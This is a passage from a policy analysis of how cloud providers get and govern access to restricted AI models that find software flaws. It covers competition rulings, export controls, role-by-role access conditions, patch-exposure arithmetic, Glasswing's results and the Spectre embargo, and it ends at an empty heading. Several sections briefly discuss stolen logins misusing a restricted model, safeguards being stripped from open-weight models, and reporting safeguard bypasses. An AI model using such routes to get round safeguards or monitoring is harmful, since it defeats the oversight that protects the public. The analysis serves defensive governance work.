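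The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by around £500 million a year if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, but it did not estimate that prices actually were 5% too high. It also did not find that Google had the same market power as AWS and Microsoft, because Google's share was much smaller. The competition objection is therefore weaker against Google, even though all three companies joined Glasswing on the same day.

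The CMA's findings on AI give critics less support. It considered all three companies strong in AI services, partly because of their partnerships with developers, and considered other cloud providers significantly weaker. But it found that AI played only a limited role in how customers chose a cloud. It also concluded that cloud credits were not harming competition, but warned that they could if they grew or changed in scope. Credits for restricted security models might count as such a change, though $25 million is tiny in a market where UK customers alone spent £10.5 billion in 2024.

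The European Commission later took a different view of AI's importance. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that AWS and Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which would subject them to stricter competition rules. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that the final decision could come within weeks. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission said AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers bought cloud services. The market may have changed in the year between the two authorities' findings, or they may have weighed similar evidence differently.

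Britain has moved more cautiously. The 2025 inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board declined to investigate whether to do so. It accepted voluntary commitments on data-transfer fees and on making clouds work together (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The board cited changes the companies had already made, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* reported that in October the CMA said both companies could do more and that it might still open a full cloud investigation.

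The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed giving the company strategic market status in that area. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The case has some bearing on restricted models because the CMA wants to examine whether Microsoft limits customers' choice by bundling its security products with other software. If Microsoft put a restricted model into a security product that customers already receive in a bundle, a competing security firm would struggle even if its product were better.

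None of these authorities has examined restricted models. Their work supports the premise that AWS and Microsoft can keep the customers they attract, but it doesn't show how many customers choose a cloud because of early access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. That number could well be small.

### Smaller and European providers

Many small cloud companies build on Linux and other open-source software, so even those without access to restricted models benefit when a Glasswing participant finds a flaw and the maintainers publish a fix. They get less help with the private code they use to create customer accounts, check permissions and move virtual machines. A participant searching its own systems has no reason to look at that code and usually can't.

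Early warning also matters because, once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was. A company that hears of the flaw only then must install the fix before attackers develop an exploit, which is why access to early warnings caused disputes long before Mythos. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its successful exploitation had fallen from months to two minutes, ITWeb reported. Garman was promoting security products, and two minutes is very unlikely to be typical of every flaw. But if AI can write exploits quickly, learning of a flaw even a few days late could leave a company open to attack.

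Smaller providers are less excluded than they were in April, because they can now apply to both developers' programmes. In June Anthropic promised further expansion in the US and overseas and a larger verification scheme. It delivered at least part of this with the tiers it opened in October. But a small provider may still fail to get the top tier, which the three large providers kept automatically.

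Small providers also face difficulties that access to restricted models would not solve. Kirkwood reports that OVHcloud, a French provider, told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle to customers switching clouds or using more than one. Giving OVHcloud access to Mythos would help it protect its existing customers, which is a good reason to do it, but would not remove those barriers.

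The problem is more awkward for European "sovereign" clouds, which aim to keep data and operations under European control so that a foreign government can't cut them off. If their operators need an American model to find flaws as quickly as attackers do, they still depend on a US company and US export rules. Glasswing's twelve named launch participants were all based in the United States. Anthropic has not named the foreign organisations it added later, so it is unclear whether they include any European cloud provider.

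European governments are trying to reduce this dependence. The RUSI commentary describes a European Commission package that includes support for European AI tools and a proposed law on cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Neither effort gives a European cloud provider an equivalent of Mythos today.

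### Australia's loss of access

A foreign government can lose access quickly, as Australia learned in June 2026. Its national security agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure had received access to Mythos Preview only two weeks earlier, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

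Information Age treated the order as the end of Australia's access, though the order named Mythos 5 and Australia had received Mythos Preview. The difference may have mattered little if the agencies expected to move to the newer model. Phil Laufenberg, the chief AI officer of La Trobe University, warned that any process relying on such models could break without notice. Others called for Australia to develop its own AI.

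American customers lost access as well. Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals quickly and at scale, so it turned off both models for everyone, as TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* explains. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Organisations outside that group had to wait, whatever their nationality.

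The episode supports the critics' claim that foreign defenders' access is precarious, but it complicates their complaint about private power. Anthropic had chosen to include Australia, but the US government overrode it. AWS and the other cloud providers did not make that decision. An extra place in Glasswing would not have made Australia safer, because the order applied to every place. Australia would have needed a legal assurance from Washington, or a capable model that the United States could not turn off.

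On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud. A large cloud provider can therefore widen access considerably for one government while doing little for another.

Hurel expects excluded countries to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One example in the RUSI commentary is Singapore's national programme, which is building on Qwen, a Chinese model. The US government cannot switch off a downloaded model, but whoever runs it can also remove its safeguards. Broad exclusion might therefore spread the kind of tool that the restrictions were supposed to contain.

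Hurel also warns against overstating the value of early access. Many successful attacks exploit weak passwords, deceptive emails or unpatched software, and a provider that neglects these will not become secure by getting access to Mythos. This somewhat weakens both the objection about exclusion and the case for hurrying to include the largest providers.

### Whether a wider circle would cause more leaks

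The main reply to the critics is that each new participant adds risk. An attacker could steal an employee's login and use the restricted model, or a dishonest employee could pass on details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic had reason for caution. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft in which the company warned of models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

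As a hypothetical example, if each participant had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with 12 participants and 87% with 200. Real participants differ, and a leak from one might do far more harm than a leak from another, but a developer can't keep adding organisations and expect the risk to stay the same.

However, the risk depends on more than the number of organisations with access. The draft that Platformer quotes leaked from Anthropic itself, through human error and a badly configured publishing system, before Glasswing had begun. No partner caused that leak, though it revealed only the model's existence and not the model itself. A company with 50 trained users might also pose less risk than one with 5,000.

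The reply is most convincing against adding hosts, because running a model in more data centres means protecting more copies of its weights, the numbers that make it work. It is much less convincing against letting more defenders send requests to a model that stays on its existing servers, because the developer can monitor those users and cut off a stolen account. Both developers have already accepted much of this risk by expanding their programmes.

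The risk of leaks justifies limiting how many providers have access, but it does not justify reserving that access for the largest ones. Replacing a large provider with a smaller one would leave the number unchanged, so the risk of leaks favours the large provider only if its security is better.

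## The case for access on conditions, role by role

Access should be decided separately for each of a cloud provider's roles, because each role needs different access. When AWS searches its storage software for flaws, its engineers need to send code to the model and read the answers. When AWS hosts the model, its machines hold the weights, but nobody at AWS normally needs to read what customers ask. Billing those customers takes little more than their names and usage. Amazon staff who build competing products don't need the restricted model at all. Approving AWS as a whole could give staff access their work doesn't require, and refusing it would stop engineers from using the model to find flaws in the storage software.

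Anthropic already separates some roles, with one approval for internal work and another for customer services. Supporters of conditional access would extend this principle to what a provider's staff may see, record and pass on.

### Differential access

A 2025 framework for AI developers, called differential access, is the most detailed plan for matching access to users. Its aim is to distribute a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. There are three approaches:

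- **Promote access**, for weaker models. The developer releases the model widely and may subsidise defenders who use it.
- **Manage access**, for riskier models. Vetted users get abilities that the model refuses to everyone else.
- **Deny by default**, for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a handful of defenders can use the model directly, though the developer might run simulated attacks for others as a service.

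The choice depends first on what the model can do. The framework uses the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is at level 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, which is roughly how Anthropic can offer Fable 5.2 to the public while vetting the users of Mythos 5.2.

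Next, the developer sets a specific goal. "Safer open-source software" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether software maintainers or outside researchers should come first. The developer then rates possible users on maturity, which is an organisation's ability to keep the model secure and put it to use, and criticality, which is how much others would suffer if the organisation failed.

In the framework, "keystone defenders" are organisations that can use the model well and that many people depend on. Examples include AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They share first priority with critical organisations that lack the skills to use such a model, such as many power companies, which developers would reach mainly through the security firms and equipment makers that serve them. Independent researchers come second because they can use the model well but few people depend on them directly.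 Everyone needs a decent security record, a way to monitor use of the model, and no history of major regulatory violations.

Suppose an AI developer wants cloud providers to fix flaws in their hypervisors before attackers get a comparable model. AWS would rate highly on both qualities. In the framework's sample tiers, it would get the full model with minimal safeguards. A security start-up would get a version that can demonstrate a flaw but not plan an attack on a chosen target. The framework also suggests a small coalition of keystone defenders, much like Project Glasswing, and a 90-day head start for major software makers.

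The scheme fits a cloud provider badly in other respects. It rates a whole company, so AWS's excellent score as a defender would also apply to the team that sells Continuum. Market share counts towards criticality, so the dominance that worries competition authorities would give AWS higher priority. The framework leaves competition law to others, but suggests that an independent body could vet applicants when the developer and the applicant are rivals, which would suit Anthropic and Google.

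It also mostly treats defenders as users who receive a model from its developer, but a cloud provider may deliver the model too. If AWS's engineers used Mythos through Bedrock, AWS would run part of the system that records their use.

Monitoring can also create a risk for the provider. The developer would want to read prompts to catch misuse, but the provider's prompts may contain its private hypervisor code, and the developer may be a competitor. The framework mentions encryption methods that could let a developer analyse patterns of use without reading the content. The developer would probably still need to read some prompts, though, to judge whether an engineer was repairing a system or planning to attack it.

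The framework also gives reason to doubt that the largest providers need priority, since they have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI for security anyway. It lists whether they face real barriers as a question for further research. Power companies have a clearer need for help because they often lack the staff to use these tools.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries of regulation

A provider that hosts AI for others could also help to enforce the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should do the same for advanced AI, standing between governments and AI developers. They described four functions and judged how feasible each was at the time:

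| Function | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a model | Good against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Keep data on customers and the computing power they use | High, since providers already collect much of it for billing |
| Verification | Check who customers are and whether they are training or running a large model | Likely for these checks, but not for details such as the training data |
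| Enforcement | Cut off customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts, but not for a particular model unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |

The proposal mainly concerns customers who rent raw computing power. Services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, fall outside it, although Heim and colleagues thought the four functions could still help there. Enforcement should be easier on Bedrock because AWS has to know which model a customer is calling, so it could cut a customer off from Mythos without inspecting any code.

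The bigger difference is that Heim and colleagues wanted providers to watch AI developers, whereas under a restricted access arrangement the developer also needs to watch the provider. They also argued that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing use "internal". Applied to restricted models, this rule would make AWS's security team a Bedrock customer like any other, with the same identity checks and logs as a bank.

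### What became of the US customer checks

Heim and colleagues used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as their case study. The order required cloud companies to report foreign customers who used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach that threshold.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required cloud companies to run a "Customer Identification Program" to identify and report on foreign customers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse of cloud services would work better than identity checks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must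 Protect Privacy*, because providers would have had to ask Americans for proof of their status too in order to find out who was foreign. CDT also thought some of the required reports would break a US law that bars providers from disclosing customer records without a subpoena or other legal process.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not automatically end the proposal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) also based it on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. Still, the proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records no step after the consultation closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted.

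A different kind of customer check took effect on 19 November 2026 under US export controls on AI chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information to check this, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also binds data centre operators, including American ones. Operators may now need information about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

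This is the closest the United States has come to adopting the verification and enforcement functions, and it may not last. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Bureau then supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

The rule does little to control restricted models. It applies according to a customer's location and computing power, but a thief with a stolen password could misuse Mythos from Ohio with very little of it. The rule also removed an export-control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The practical change is small because the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing that category. For now, developers'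 vetting does more than these rules to control who uses a restricted model.

### What conditions could look like

The table below is an illustration, not a summary of any existing contract. It assumes that one provider has all four roles and that the developer decides who may use the model.

| Role | May do with the model | May see | Must log | Must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Search its own systems for flaws and test exploits in isolation | Answers about its own code and the open-source code it uses | Who ran each search, on which system, and what happened to each confirmed flaw | Test customers' systems without permission, or give outputs to product or AI teams |
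| Host | Run the model for customers the developer has approved | Usage volumes and technical faults, but not prompts or answers except in an agreed emergency | All staff access to the servers that hold the model | Copy the weights elsewhere, or let staff use the model without approval |
| Seller | Advertise the model, bill for it and help customers apply | Customers' names, approval status and spending | Discounts, credits and referrals | Decide who gets approved, or make access depend on buying other products |
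| Rival developer | Use only the public version, on public terms | Published results | The sources of its own training data | Train its models on the restricted model's outputs, or get those outputs from colleagues |

Separate teams make these limits workable. A rule about passing on outputs would have little effect if the same engineer used Mythos to search Google's servers and also trained Gemini. The provider would therefore give the developer a list of staff in the defender and host teams, and anyone on that list would wait for a fixed period before moving to the AI team.

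The training ban is needed because a company can train a cheaper model to copy a stronger one's answers. Several thousand worked examples of how Mythos finds flaws could be more valuable to a rival than the flaws themselves. A sensible contract would ban training on saved prompts and answers but let the provider use the model's suggestions for ordinary repairs to its code, even if the provider later trains a programming model on all its code.

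The provider and developer also need to agree in advance where to report each kind of flaw. The provider would fix flaws in its own code and warn customers who need to act. It would report flaws in open-source software privately to the maintainers, and flaws in a competitor's product to that competitor. If the provider found a bypass of the restricted model's safeguards, it would tell a named contact at the developer, and both would know beforehand when either could go to the government. Reporting a bypass is the most delicate case, because the provider may also be an investor or a rival, as Amazon was when it reported on Anthropic's Fable 5.

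Reports to maintainers should meet a minimum standard. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Mozilla's count of 271 bugs that Mythos identified for a single version of the Firefox browser, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla has the staff and automated systems to handle that many, but a volunteer who maintains a small library does not, and could receive reports of the same flaw from three cloud providers in one week. Each report should therefore include a test that reproduces the flaw and, where possible, a patch, and the providers should check for duplicates before sending it.

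### Whether anyone could verify the separation

Critics can fairly object that outsiders have no good way to check what happens inside a company with many thousands of employees. Even if a provider kept perfect logs, its security engineers could still tell colleagues over lunch which tasks the model did well.

Some of the limits are easier to check than others. A rival needs many outputs to train a model on them, and copying that many leaves traces. The developer can also keep its own record if the provider's defender team uses the model through the developer's service instead of the provider's cloud. For hosting, technical barriers might keep the provider's staff away from prompts and weights, and auditors could test them.

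Conditions can protect weights and outputs much better than know-how. Logs won't record what people say about the model over lunch, and though a contract can forbid such conversations, the developer would rarely find out about them. The best remedy for leaked know-how is probably to let competitors use the model sooner, because a tip about what Mythos does well gives a company little advantage if its rivals can try the model themselves.

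### Whether conditions slow urgent work

The other main objection is that approval could take too long during an attack. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a provider's login service and the engineer who wrote the code isn't on the approved list, that engineer can't reasonably wait two days for access. The usual answer is an emergency exception, under which the engineer gets access at once, the system records everything, and the model's developer reviews the case afterwards. The provider could also approve in advance the people responsible for its most important systems.

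For routine searches, the delay depends on which condition causes it. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of repairing flaws into stages. If *G* is the cost of generating suspected flaws, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing fixes and *T* of reviewing and releasing those fixes, then:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / number of genuine flaws

Suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws, 200 are genuine, and an engineer needs two hours to check each report. Checking takes 2,000 hours, or ten hours for every genuine flaw, before anyone writes a patch. Logging that took an extra minute per report would add about 17 hours. But if a condition stopped engineers from building test exploits and so made each check an hour longer, it would add 1,000 hours. Developers should therefore require logging freely but be very reluctant to restrict the tests that show whether a flaw is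 real.

Conditions can also shut out whole groups of users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's requirement for human review of safety alerts excludes most Bedrock customers, who may have to wait for AWS to support that review or go to Anthropic directly.

Strict conditions could also favour large providers, since a cloud company with 40 employees can't maintain four separate teams. Deciding access role by role reduces this problem, because a small company that neither trains nor resells models only has to meet the defender's conditions.

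## Whether early access for providers protects their customers

A cloud provider's early access protects its customers if a fix reaches the software they depend on before attackers can exploit the flaw. That depends largely on who has to install the fix.

### From discovery to repair

A provider can fix a flaw in the hypervisor it runs without customers having to install anything. After the model flags a suspicious piece of code, an engineer reproduces the problem in an isolated copy, works out what an attacker could gain, then writes and tests a fix. The provider installs the fix on a few machines, watches for faults and continues in batches, because a bad update installed everywhere at once could cause an outage. Some fixes can go into a running hypervisor. For others, the provider must move customers' virtual machines to different computers or restart them, and customers may notice a restart.

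A flaw in nginx, a program many organisations use to run their websites, takes more steps to fix. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws in open-source software lists a high-severity one that its models found in nginx. The finder reports such a flaw privately to nginx's maintainers, who write a fix and publish a new version. The makers of Linux systems then package it for their users. After that, every customer has to learn about the update, check that it doesn't break their website, and install it.

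Under shared responsibility, a cloud provider can't patch the software its customers manage. It can send warnings, update the services it manages itself, and block requests that look like a known attack, although attackers often find a way to reword them. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into thousands of other products. No cloud provider could have found and fixed all the affected software alone. That work took a huge effort over several months, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

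### A worked example

Suppose a fix for a flaw is ready on day 0, and attackers learn how to exploit the flaw on day 10. If the flaw is in a layer the cloud provider runs, and the provider has patched everything by day 7, no customer is exposed.

A slow provider does much worse. If it finished on day 14 and nobody was protected until then, all 10,000 customers would be exposed for four days. That is 40,000 customer-days, where a customer-day is one customer running the flawed software for one day while attackers know how to exploit the flaw.

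Now suppose the customers must install the fix themselves, and half of those still unpatched do so every 30 days. The total exposure is:

exposure = *N* × (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*L*/*h*)

- *N* is the number of customers with the flaw, here 10,000.
- *h* is the half-life, the time in which half of the unpatched customers install the fix, here 30 days.
- *L* is the lead time, the number of days between customers getting the fix and attackers learning to exploit the flaw, here 10.
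- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.

When the attackers arrive, 79% of customers, or about 7,900, are still unpatched. Each of them takes about 43 more days to patch on average, for a total of about 344,000 customer-days.

The formula assumes that every customer can get the fix on day 0 and that all attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment. It also assumes that a customer who has waited three months is as likely to patch tomorrow as one who has waited three days. This last assumption is probably too optimistic, since an organisation that has ignored an update for three months may well never install it.

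Changing the lead time and the half-life gives these totals, in customer-days:

| Half-life | No lead time | 10 days' lead | 20 days' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 433,000 | 344,000 | 273,000 |
| 15 days | 216,000 | 136,000 | 86,000 |
| 7 days | 101,000 | 38,000 | 14,000 |

Doubling the lead time in the original example saves about 71,000 customer-days, while halving the half-life saves about 207,000. For software that customers run, getting them to install updates faster would therefore help more than finding each flaw a little earlier.

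Early discovery still reduces exposure in both layers. With no lead time, a provider that needs seven days to patch would leave its customers exposed for 70,000 customer-days. Ten days of lead time removes all of that. In the customers' own software, the same ten days removes slightly more, about 89,000 customer-days, but 344,000 remain.

In practice, customers rarely get ten days before attackers learn of a flaw. The maintainers must publish a fix before customers can install it, and attackers can use what is published to find the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them by the day the flaw's official record came out. Those flaws were unusually attractive, since attackers had exploited only about 1% of all flaws published in 2025 by the end of the year. But for the flaws that matter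 most, customers often have no lead time, or attacks have already begun. The best reason to give a provider early warning is that it can repair its own layer before anyone publishes the flaw or a fix.

Lead times are also likely to shrink. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic is shortening the deadline because it considers a flaw found by one model increasingly likely to be found by another. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will hold back the full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. Even if attackers needed those details to exploit a flaw, half of the customers in the example would still be unpatched when the details were published.

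Exposure to a software flaw also doesn't always lead to a break-in, and most break-ins start another way. Pesoli and colleagues quote Verizon's finding that attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of the breaches it studied, and through stolen or misused login details in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, put software flaws at 33%. A provider that patched perfectly would still leave most of the other routes open.

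### What Glasswing has produced

Anthropic publishes results from its own searches of open-source software and from reports by Glasswing's partners about their own systems. Neither set has separate totals for cloud platforms.

The open-source figures are the more detailed. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on open-source security, recorded what Anthropic's dashboard said in May, and the current dashboard runs to 2 November:

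| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. That rate is impressive, but the firms had not reviewed about five-sixths of the candidates.

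By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: maintainers were still within the usual 90-day window, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90-day window was a much weaker explanation. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500, though maintainers will reject or decide not to act on some of those reports.

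Anthropic's critics think the results are worse than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, just 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the dashboard's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629, and Anthropic has not explained the gap between the two records. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in how people rank them, but anyone can check its count. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release the details. Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

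Assessments of how serious the flaws are also differ. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 officially numbered flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may be of little use to attackers, or private reporting may have let maintainers fix them in time, so the low number is weak evidence of how serious they are.

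The partners found far more, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Of these and about 5,500 more from Anthropic's open-source work, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that more than 9,300 patches had come out by October. That is about 7% of the flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may have reported the flaws they found but not their repairs.

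ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that the data came from 33 reports and that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. It has not said how many of the flaws were in AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, or how many of those were in layers that customers share.

The closest thing to a figure for a cloud platform comes from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites. In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed. It also wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws across its products and cloud several times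 faster than before, but gave no numbers.

AWS has published some details of a flaw in Firecracker, its open-source program for keeping different customers' virtual machines apart. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an AWS bulletin published on the day Glasswing launched, reports that someone with full control of a virtual machine could crash the Firecracker process running it and might, under further conditions, run code on the underlying computer. The case for provider access is about flaws of this kind, but the bulletin also states that "No AWS service is affected". The flaw was in an optional feature, and only those running Firecracker on their own machines had to act.

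Anthropic found this flaw and reported it through AWS's ordinary channel for outside researchers. AWS needed only the finding, so the case is not evidence that AWS's own access to Mythos protected anyone.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a program of the same type, left unnamed because nobody had patched the flaw yet. The flaw let a malicious customer write into the memory of the host computer. Mythos Preview could probably have used it to crash the host, but failed to build an exploit that took control. Models can clearly find flaws in the isolation between cloud customers, but it is much less clear how many of those flaws would let an attacker break that isolation.

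By the time it launched a new programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software in October, Anthropic (2026) had itself concluded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Finding flaws or fixing them

If providers already know of more flaws than they can fix, a model that is better at finding them will mostly add to the backlog. Like Anthropic, Pesoli and colleagues think the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to dealing with them, and they use public figures to estimate the costs.

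One estimate of the cost of finding and checking vulnerabilities starts with Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $420 to $830. For checking, the estimate uses an earlier project in which Mozilla received 112 reports about Firefox from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour spent between half an hour and two hours on each report, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Checking could easily cost more than running the model, even before the cost of writing patches.

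Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that the hours and wages in that calculation are assumptions. The figure of 22 out of 112 also needs careful interpretation, because Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports were true positives. The other 90 probably described real bugs that Mozilla did not count as security vulnerabilities. Reviewing them would still have taken time, but they would have been far less of a nuisance than reports of bugs that don't exist.

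The open-source totals fit the argument well. Anthropic's models produced almost 15,000 new candidate flaws between May and November, while maintainers patched about 530 flaws. In October Anthropic began offering projects regular free scans whose results go to maintainers without a human check first. This sped up reporting but moved the work of checking onto the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

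Mozilla, by contrast, kept up with its 271 Mythos findings in Firefox and fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. It managed this because its automated systems could already reproduce bugs, remove duplicates, test patches and ship updates. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic said this was because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

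A large cloud provider looks more like Mozilla than like a volunteer, because it owns the code, employs the engineers and controls the machines. The difficulty of finding flaws may therefore still be what limits its repairs, in which case a better model would lead fairly directly to more of them. This reading of the evidence is the most favourable to provider access. However, the Claude Security customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so their results support giving companies good tools for their own code more than they support giving providers access to restricted models.

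Nobody outside the providers can test the comparison with Mozilla. Pesoli and colleagues had no data from a cloud platform, and they warn that well-resourced organisations publish their successes far more often than their failures. They also see a drawback in keeping a model within a small group, because outsiders can't tell whether the model reduced the total amount of security work or only created a private backlog.

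Providers could also help with the open-source bottleneck. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on open-source software pay for checking flaws and drafting fixes before they contact the maintainers. If AWS did this for nginx, the maintainers would have much less to do.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Large cloud companies have had early warning of serious flaws before. In June 2017 Google's security researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in how their processors save time by running instructions that may turn out not to be needed. One flaw, Meltdown, let a program read memory reserved for the operating system. The other, Spectre, could make programs leak their own secret data. On a shared cloud computer, one customer might have used such a flaw to read another's passwords.

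The companies kept the flaws under embargo, so that only selected parties, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, knew about them while fixes were being prepared. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed odd changes to Linux and the news came out on 3 January.

The embargo worked for the layers that the large providers ran. On the day of publication, Amazon said it had already protected all but a small single-digit percentage of the virtual machines on its main computing service and would finish within hours. Microsoft had updated most of Azure and brought forward the remaining restarts. Both cases are close to the provider in the worked example that finishes before the attackers arrive. But Amazon also told customers to update the operating systems on their own virtual machines, and most customers had roughly zero lead time because they could start only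 after publication.

Smaller providers objected that they, too, had been given no time to prepare. DigitalOcean said that Intel's embargo had limited how well it could assess the flaws' effect on its service. Scaleway, Packet and other mid-sized companies set up a shared chat channel to swap test results and advice. If such a provider had 10,000 customers and needed seven days to patch, they would have been exposed for up to 70,000 customer-days because the provider was not on the list for early notice.

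Intel did not give the US government early warning either. It told members of Congress that it had not alerted US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, because it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. Lawmakers grew angrier when the press reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers first, and a Senate committee held a hearing in July 2018.

Early warning did not guarantee good repairs. Later that January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its processor updates because they were causing unexpected restarts, even though highly skilled engineers had had several months to get them right.

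Linux developers also complained that Intel had kept teams at different companies from talking to each other. In 2019 they published a written process for embargoed hardware flaws, with an encrypted mailing list and a way to bring in more experts. The process improved cooperation among the people writing the fixes, but it gave small cloud companies no right to a warning, and chip makers kept much of the control over whom to tell.

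### The Xen project's warning list

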